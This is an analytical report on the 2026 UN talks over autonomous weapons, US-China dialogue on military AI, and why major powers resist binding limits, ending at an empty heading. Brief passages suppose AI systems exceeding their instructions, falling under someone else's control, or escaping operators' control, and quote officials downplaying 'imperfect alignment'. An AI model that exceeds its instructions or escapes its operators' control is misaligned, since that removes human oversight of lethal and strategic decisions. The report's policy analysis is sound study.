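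The conference was due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni, and Russia kept taking the floor to raise objections and propose small amendments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). One diplomat thought the positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed a one-year negotiation, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands".

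### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Over about the next ten hours, the majority gave up most of what it had asked for, one phrase at a time. Its concessions concerned the kind of law that the expert group would have to aim for. A mandate creates no law by itself, and even a mandate to negotiate a protocol would not have obliged any state to accept the result.

| Time | Wording | Legal consequence |
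|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol" | The group must aim for a treaty that binds the states that accept it |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Both the treaty and the negotiations become optional |
| Friday afternoon | "framework protocol" | The result is still a treaty, but it may mostly restate existing law |
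| Friday night | "protocol" | The unclear word "framework" disappears, and the aim is an ordinary treaty again |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | Some provisions become voluntary, and states may depart from the treaty form if they agree to |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A treaty is no longer the expected form |
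| About 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing in the instrument has to be binding, but it must contain limits |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The group need not negotiate, and the instrument need not prohibit or restrict anything |

The treaty supporters' largest concession was to give up the word "protocol", which means an agreement that binds the states that accept it. An "instrument" could also be a political declaration, which a later government can ignore without breaking the law. By 2 a.m. the drafters had postponed the question of binding force.

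Russia still objected, reportedly to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Without those words, the group can still propose bans, but a state that opposes bans can now say that the mandate doesn't call for any.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" is harder to assess. "Negotiate" implies that governments are bargaining over commitments, while "elaborate" can simply mean that experts are developing a text. But diplomats have also used "elaborate" for treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. That mandate named a convention as its goal, however, whereas the parties in Geneva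 had already removed "protocol". Without "negotiate" or "protocol", nothing in the Geneva mandate commits the group to a treaty.

### The mandate the parties adopted

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them.

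The group has to consider how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law further. Its report must also recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works and adopts its report by consensus.

The mandate lasts two years, with ten days of meetings in Geneva each year. The 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The group's chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to the annual meeting in 2028. The UN estimates that a ten-day round of meetings costs $348,700. The parties also endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. They added one full-time post to the small unit that supports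 the convention.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself and, for the first time, recommend whether it should be binding. It has 20 days of meetings for this harder task, compared with 30 under the old mandate. Both treaty proposals would have given it more time.

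The consensus rule also applies to the recommendation. The United States or Russia can prevent the group from recommending a protocol, and Austria or Brazil can prevent it from recommending a voluntary code, so the American proposal of 4 November did not win outright either. But the veto is more useful to the states that want no new rules than to those that want a treaty, because the first group will have what it wants if no recommendation is made in 2028.

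### Collapse or first step

In a press release that Ziegler reproduces, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" and said states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating" the use of autonomous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", because Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

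The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework".

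The ICRC was more measured. It regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called the result a missed opportunity. But it also said the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

These judgments differ partly because the speakers compare the outcome with different things. The group's 2023 mandate covered the parts of an instrument, and it has now moved to the whole, so the Swiss are right that drafting can begin. But the conference failed to deliver what nearly 100 states had asked for that week or to meet Guterres's deadline. "Collapse" fits the attempt to start treaty negotiations but not the conference, which adopted a decision. The Swiss phrase "aimed at regulating" overstates the result, since the parties had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text a few hours earlier.

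The optimistic reading also depends on the group acting on its new task. The mandate requires it to consider whether existing law needs developing, which states have argued about since 2014, but does not oblige states that have always answered no to change their position by 2028.

### How far the United States was responsible

Reports of the conference disagree about who blocked the stronger text. The Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, attributed the failure to Russian objections. The Associated Press wrote that campaigners blamed obstruction "largely" on Russia but also accused the United States. Jurist held both countries responsible. A Swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes named only the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

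The details of the last night suggest that Russia was mainly responsible for blocking agreement. According to Løvold, only the Russian delegation objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Delegates suspected a tactic, because a diplomat who says he lacks instructions can refuse every compromise without defending the refusal. Outsiders cannot tell whether he really lacked them.

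The American role is clearer in the earlier concessions. The United States had stated in writing that it wanted a non-binding instrument, and the majority weakened the word "protocol" during the night, hoping to win over both countries. It therefore shares responsibility for the loss of the treaty goal, even if it said little at 3 a.m. The adopted text matches the American proposal on the number of meeting days, but not on the five-year timetable or the instrument's voluntary status.

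It is less certain whether the United States would have blocked the 2 a.m. text on its own. The text left open whether an agreement would be binding, which Washington might have been able to accept, and no public account names an American objection to it. But the decisive meetings were closed, and once Russia had refused, American diplomats didn't need to state their position. If Russia had given way, they would have had to accept the word "negotiate" or object to it themselves.

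## US-China talks on military AI in 2025 and 2026, and the experts behind them

On 20 November 2026, the day the Geneva conference was supposed to end, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before. Diplomats in Geneva had argued about the role of people for years. Bessent's account is the only record of the agreement.

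The Shenzhen summit was the presidents' third of the year, and they discussed AI at all three. The first two produced a plan for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Shortly before the second, two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals for what such talks should achieve.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The official talks on AI had lapsed after a single session in Geneva in May 2024, but the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued. Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, called the Geneva session "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve.

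In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details. Concern had risen in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Hass thought the presidents had committed to some progress, because they announced the talks knowing they would meet again in September.

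Hass expected the talks to focus on AI-assisted hacking and threats to critical infrastructure. R. David Edelman, another former official in the dialogue, added the risk that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, though he was not sure the presidents could discuss anything so sensitive. Most of these dangers come at least partly from third parties, so the two governments could cooperate on them without limiting their own armed forces. Limits on autonomous weapons would be much harder to agree on.

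The idea of an incident channel came out of trade diplomacy. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, which the US trade representative also attended. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that American officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Bessent compared the idea to "any cross-border activity" and said the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other.

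### What the governments wrote down in September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The two lists have nearly identical passages on AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

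The White House published its version late on the Friday night. It called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use this term. China's list differs slightly, using "AI" throughout.

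Neither passage mentions weapons or defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear how serious an event would have to be before a government used the channel, or what that government would have to tell the other side. An incident might include both a program that escaped its operators' control and a drone that fired on the wrong ship, or only the program.

China's list ends with a commitment not counted among the eight, an agreement by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The ministry did not link the memorandum to AI, but it would involve the people who operate the weapons.

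China also published a separate account of the summit, affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The new sentence is broader but vaguer, because the 2024 statement named a particular decision that people must control. Governments could accept the new sentence and still disagree about almost every weapon.

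Lonergan treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's conduct and communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to war. She does not regard them as arms control. They include no enforcement or verification, and they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. Both governments have some reason to want confidence-building measures. They are competing fiercely over military AI, but both worry about its effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

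### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and mentions no commitment on military decisions.

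Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump also said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but that he gave no details.

Bessent was more specific the next day, but he described the agreement in three ways, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

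- People should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover every military decision, including a drone's choice of which tank to hit. The other two would cover only major actions. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and release a thousand drones that picked their own targets, because a person had launched the operation. Whether the agreement affects autonomous weapons therefore depends on which version the presidents meant.

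They may not have agreed on any exact wording. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent also had a reason to make the agreement sound substantial, because he was listing the achievements of Trump's trip. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits.

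Still, the presidents most likely said something similar, and Bessent described it as a rule. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi could have agreed to a general statement like that without changing Chinese policy. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is much better evidence of agreement, because officials negotiated its wording and the White House published it.

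The September commitments also show little sign of progress. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions the AI dialogue session due in November or indicates that the incident channel is operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Each wrote from their own country's perspective, and their proposals overlap but are not identical.

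Sisson was concerned with cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that leaders use to command nuclear forces. She argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the strike, and might not be able to tell.

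Jiang suggested explicit red lines under which AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and the two countries would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warned, both governments could use identical language to justify different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue's 2024 glossary had not provided common definitions.

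His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. In the kind of accident he had in mind, according to AsiaOne, one country's defensive AI detects suspicious network activity and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. With a hotline, the first government could at least explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

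Only the hotline has a close counterpart in what the governments announced:

| Proposal | Author | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or important infrastructure | Sisson | No specific commitment; Bessent's claim might cover such an attack if it counts as "major" |
| AI never decides by itself to use nuclear weapons | Jiang | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over this decision in 2024; in 2026 China repeated only the general principle |
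| AI never attacks nuclear command systems by itself, and infrastructure is protected | Jiang | No specific commitment |
| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang | None |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | A channel for AI incidents, not described as military, and a planned memorandum between the armed forces |

### Did the experts influence the governments?

The article could have influenced the incident channel, but there was little time for a think tank's proposal to become Treasury policy. Bessent was promoting the channel by the weekend of 19 and 20 September, a week or two after the article appeared. Members of the dialogue may have briefed officials earlier, since AsiaOne describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions. But no official has credited the article or the dialogue with the channel, and neither government has publicly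 endorsed the proposals.

The idea of a hotline could also have come from elsewhere. Washington and Moscow had one during the Cold War, and commentators compared the new channel to it before the summit began. Sisson's rule on cyberattacks and Jiang's shared definition are more distinctive, so they would have been easier to trace to the article, but neither appears in what the governments published. Officials may have taken only the easiest suggestion from the article, or they could equally have thought of a hotline without reading it.

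The same difficulty affects the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) recall that they too argued for human control of nuclear weapons before China agreed to it.

Edelman said that experts in Track 2 talks can explore possible overlaps in policy because governments have "total deniability" about the results. That deniability also makes any participant's claim of influence hard to test, so proof may never emerge. Edelman himself claimed only that a Track 2 dialogue has more time than official diplomacy, never more access. Officials cannot spend 100 hours discussing one subject or write a 50-page study of each part of it. He hoped the extra work had improved the experts' ideas, and governments could take some of them or walk away.

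There is not enough evidence to show that Sisson and Jiang influenced the September agreement. Their article may be more useful now, because the governments have announced a channel without deciding what it is for. Jiang's three messages (accidental, unauthorised, still under investigation) would be a practical start, and officials could adopt them without a treaty.

### Would anyone answer the hotline?

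The United States and China already have a military hotline for crises, but its record is poor. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies cites this episode to question whether the hotline is useful.

Freeman's explanation is that junior Chinese officers have no authority to take the initiative. She wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An AI incident could leave only minutes to respond. A second telephone line would not solve this problem, because the leaders would still have to authorise duty officers in advance to pass on basic facts, such as whether their own side had ordered an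 operation. The planned military memorandum could include such an authorisation, but neither government has said it will.

A hotline call might not help even if the other government answers, because that government still has to decide whether the explanation is true. American and Chinese experts had already faced this problem in their exercise in Thailand. An attacker could also use the hotline to pass off a deliberate strike as an accident.

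Supporters of regular talks can reply that a crisis is the worst time to start communicating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular meetings would let officials agree in advance on what counts as an incident and whom to call. Meetings alone would not give a Chinese duty officer permission to pick up the phone, but officials could raise that problem there, and it would be much harder to solve during an emergency.

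Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defends dialogue even for its own sake. She told an audience in San Francisco in July that the United States learns from talks where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. If Americans shut themselves out, she said, they could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little.

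Hass's defence is more patient. In seven years of the unofficial dialogue, he has found progress "very jagged", with unproductive meetings followed by sudden improvement. He thinks people should judge the official talks with that in mind. This approach is reasonable after only a few months, but it would also make failure hard to recognise.

### Who is responsible for AI in each government

China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. The US has no single equivalent, and AsiaOne lists the White House National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon among the bodies that share the work. So no one office is clearly responsible for turning a statement like Bessent's into instructions for the armed forces, over which his own department, the Treasury, has no authority.

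The contrast between US Treasury officials and Chinese arms control diplomats may matter less than it seems. He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York, is also an economic official. The diplomats may know the subject better, but China's armed forces do not answer to its foreign ministry, so the diplomats still need the military's cooperation to change how it uses AI.

The link with trade creates another risk, because the same American officials who discuss AI safety with China are trying to limit its access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department tightened those limits three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. China argues that governments should not use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, so it could suspend the safety talks in protest at the next American restriction on chips. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military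 AI, but his claim will be hard to test until the two governments put the understanding in writing.

### How the talks compare with a treaty

The bilateral talks cover some dangers that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably miss. The expert group's description covers only systems that can engage a target and cause loss of life. A program that disabled the computers of a nuclear command network might not fit that description, although it could do far more harm than a single drone strike. The incident channel could cover such a program because the governments have left the channel's scope so open.

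But the talks leave out nearly everything that negotiators in Geneva have tried to write. The September texts do not define an autonomous weapon or limit where, for how long or against what one may operate. They do not mention the law of war, the testing of weapons, or systems that target people. The channel would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong, whereas a treaty is meant to stop armies from using certain weapons, or using them in certain ways.

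The talks are also not legally binding. Either president could abandon them without breaking the law, and a successor could let them lapse, as the 2024 talks did. A protocol would bind every state that accepted it until that state formally withdrew. But the United States and China could refuse to join one, and a voluntary arrangement between them might then restrain them more than the protocol would.

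Russia is the most important country outside the arrangement, because it is fighting a war in which drones are central. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that the three presidents met for more than an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November to discuss nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. Russia did not join the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

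China and the United States also still disagree about the role of people. China's statements call for AI to remain under human "control". Bessent said that a human should be "involved", which is closer to the American position in Geneva. The operators of Israel's Lavender system were involved in every strike they approved, but may have controlled very little. Both governments could sincerely claim to be keeping the agreement while allowing their weapons very different degrees of autonomy, the outcome Jiang had warned about two months earlier.

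## Why the major military powers take part selectively

The major military powers do take part in some talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the expert group's last session, nearly twice the size of other delegations, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). NV was summarising a Washington Post report that relied on three people familiar with the closed talks. Washington had also formally approached at least six other governments for support, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

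The group's reports are not binding, but a former member of the US delegation writes in Just Security that their wording still matters because conclusions adopted by consensus could later become the basis of a treaty or part of customary international law. Customary law develops when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Even a government that would never join a protocol therefore has reason to contest the wording of the group's reports.

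The same two governments are much less willing to work in forums where others can go ahead without them. Both voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2025, and the United States skipped the Assembly's exchanges on military AI the following June. Governments and analysts have offered several overlapping explanations for this pattern. The explanations predict somewhat different behaviour, so the two governments' record can at least weaken some of them.

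### Military advantage

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out to accelerate "Military AI Dominance" in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not quite pursue the goals its users intended. The strategy includes one project to look for new ways of fighting with AI and another to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

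Recent wars have given governments reasons to want military AI. American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Israel's Lavender system had already generated far more targets in Gaza, and Russia has reportedly sent its forces at the front in Ukraine thousands of drones that can find and attack targets by themselves.

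The chatbot and Lavender proposed targets for people to approve, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect them. They help explain why Washington wanted to delete the requirement for human review of AI-selected targets from the expert group's report. Of these cases, only the drones in Ukraine might fall under a treaty, and it is unclear how often their crews let them attack unaided. The advantage governments see in autonomous weapons still seems to be mostly expected rather than demonstrated.

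The Pentagon is preparing for autonomous warfare. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that gives the command's mission as building large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than you do. Many of these drones may still have human pilots. The officials in charge signed the memo nine days after the Geneva conference ended. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, a year before the expert group has to report on its instrument.

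The military advantage a state gains from autonomous weapons only partly explains how strongly it resists limits on them. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, yet it abstained on the Assembly's resolution in 2024 but not in 2025. France, which has one of Europe's most advanced armies, rejected a ban in 2018 but was ready by 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Pakistan has refused to join the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but it has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2018.

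Pakistan may expect its rival India to gain more from autonomous weapons than Pakistan would. Advantage is relative, so a state that expects to lose an arms race can want a treaty even if the weapons would be useful to it. This version of the explanation fits the record better, but it still doesn't account for the choice of forum, because a government that only wanted to keep its weapons could say so in any forum.

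### The claim that existing law is enough

American officials argue that international humanitarian law already provides a framework for autonomous weapons, and the United States would prefer something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Türkiye support this position, according to Le Poidevin. There is also a humanitarian argument for it. In June 2026 President Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

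A government that sincerely held this view would accept texts that restate existing law and resist those that add to it. The September session partly fits this pattern. The law of war does not expressly require a weapon to be "predictable" or "reliable", two of the words that American and Russian delegates had removed. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian member of the Berlin panel in 2017, now works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. In Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he said the two delegations were correcting the document by taking out value judgements and bringing it into line with humanitarian law. He said everyone values human dignity, but asked how negotiators would turn it into specific treaty provisions.

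The delegations cut references to existing law. Human Rights Watch told IANS that the final report narrowed its legal framework from international law in general to humanitarian law. The broader framework includes human rights law, which the United States and Russia have both accepted in several treaties. They could reply that the weapons convention deals only with armed conflict. Even so, a government confident in existing law would not seem to need this change.

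The deletions are harder to reconcile with American policy at home. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reports that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons resemble those struck from the UN text. NSPM-11 requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. American officials evidently think it sensible to ask that a weapon be reliable, but they refused to have other governments ask this of them.

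A respectable defence of this is that it preserves discretion. A president can revise a policy every year, as NSPM-11 instructs the Pentagon to do with its directive, whereas a treaty may take decades to amend. A lawyer can therefore approve of a safeguard as policy and still object to it as law. This argument would apply even if existing law had obvious gaps, so it does not show that existing law is adequate.

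Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians depends on how well they choose targets as well as how precisely they hit them. The larger errors come from choosing the wrong target, as Lavender reportedly did at times. Careful testing could reduce such errors, but Hegseth's strategy lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". Hiebert also quotes his promise of "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Better technology could still protect civilians, but this evidence makes that a less persuasive explanation of why this administration opposes a treaty.

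### Fear that rivals would cheat

Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is right, a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. American military doctrine seems to reflect the same concern. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), relaying a Western report on an internal Pentagon document, says that people start every action under the current targeting rules, but that the revised doctrine allows for a later move to systems in which AI starts an action under human control. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars, and adversaries' success with AI, might require fully autonomous systems.

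Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, has an interest in publicising such American plans. But it published this report in Chinese, and readers in China who believe it have a reason to want autonomous weapons too, whatever American diplomats promise in Geneva.

This fear can defeat an agreement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their autonomous weapons or deploy them without limits. In the invented payoffs below, higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

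| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without any way to detect cheating, A does better by deploying, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B deploys, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

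Now suppose they sign an agreement, and B has a chance *d* of discovering a violation before A can profit from it. If B discovers one, it deploys too, and A ends up with 1. If B is keeping the agreement, A's average payoff from cheating is 5 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, which equals 5 − 4*d*. A gets 3 from keeping the agreement.

With a detection rate of 10 percent, cheating is worth 4.6, so the agreement fails. At 75 percent, it is worth only 2, so A has no reason to cheat. The break-even point is 50 percent.

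Suspicion raises the detection rate the two states need to prefer restraint. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is already cheating, and A would deploy if it found out. At a detection rate of 60 percent, restraint gives A an average payoff of 1.8 (half of 3 plus half of 0.6). Cheating gives the same average (half of 2.6 plus half of 1), so A does better with restraint only if the rate is above 60 percent.

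The break-even rate also depends on the value of the weapon. If undetected cheating were worth 9 instead of 5, the rate against an honest partner would rise from 50 to 75 percent. If it were worth only 3.5, the rate would fall to 20 percent. A treaty on autonomous weapons is probably closer to the first case, and the blinding-laser protocol, which has no inspections, is probably closer to the second.

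The example assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a state that expects to win may prefer the race. If its payoff when both deploy were 4, it would reject an agreement worth 3 even if detection were certain. A government that fears cheating would therefore want restraint it could verify, while one that expects to win would reject it.

The United States and Russia have not acted as if verification were their main obstacle. In November 2026 Washington proposed a voluntary instrument, which would give a rival even less reason to comply than a treaty would, and Russia resisted any negotiations. They may think that cheating cannot be detected, in which case asking for verification would be pointless. The headline of a Lenta.ru article on Russian and American opposition to strict limits begins with the quoted words "Control is impossible". Their fear of cheating may be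 sincere, but refusing to negotiate is equally consistent with a wish to stay ahead.

### Keeping a veto

Many states see the consensus rule as "a vital means of protecting national security", according to Just Security, because it lets them block any outcome against their interests. This explains the major powers' choice of forums better than the other explanations do. In a 2025 statement the United States called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS", and that autumn it opposed the General Assembly's resolution on the same weapons.

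The desire for a veto does not fully explain when the United States takes part. The United States spoke at the Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, although it had no veto there. Those consultations could not adopt any rules, however, so a veto would have been of little use. The UN Disarmament Commission is a clearer exception. It works by consensus, so the United States could have allowed a formal discussion of emerging technologies in 2026 and blocked any text it disliked, but it would not allow the discussion.

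A veto also doesn't explain why a state would want to block a treaty, since Austria has the same veto in Geneva as Russia and would gladly give it up. The consensus rule explains only why a reluctant government would attend, because it can do so safely and influence the wording.

### Who should govern AI

The Trump administration objects more generally to international bodies governing AI at all. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the United Nations in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies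 in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

When the United States explained its vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI, it warned of a regime that would impose centralised control on both the technology and American "warfighters". It added that it welcomed engagement with other nations on the subject outside the UN.

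Rivalry with China is part of this objection. The administration's AI Action Plan lists "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" as a policy, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. CSIS also reports that Kratsios dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". He presumably sees less need for global rules than governments that take that risk seriously.

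The United States' objection to UN authority explains why it stayed away from the exchanges of June 2026. That objection is also compatible with the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up, because two governments can talk without creating an authority over either of them. Helberg also said the administration was open to closer cooperation on some threats.

The objection to the UN explains other American decisions less well. The United States works harder than almost any other country in the expert group, which meets at the UN in Geneva with UN staff. Yet it did not endorse the voluntary document produced in February 2026 by the REAIM summits, which are outside the UN. Its officials may have disliked that text for other reasons, but an invitation to engage outside the UN means less if the government then declines to sign. The objection also cannot explain why earlier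 American governments, which were friendlier to the UN, refused a treaty as well.

### Exclusion and narrow definitions

Russia complains about its exclusion from the REAIM summits, which explains its absence from them and perhaps some of its bitterness. But exclusion does not seem to be the main reason it resists new rules on autonomous weapons. Russia opposed such rules before the first summit took place, and it has voted against every UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons since 2023, even though it could take part in drafting those resolutions.

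China, by contrast, says it supports a treaty, but one so narrow that it would barely restrict China's armed forces. One would expect a government in this position to praise the idea of a ban, avoid voting against one, and object when a proposed text might cover weapons it wanted. China has consistently done the first two.

The third is less certain. In September 2026 China let the expert group adopt a description of autonomous weapons far broader than its own. Because the description bans nothing, China gave up little by accepting it. China's position would be tested only if negotiators attached prohibitions to the description.

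### The United States

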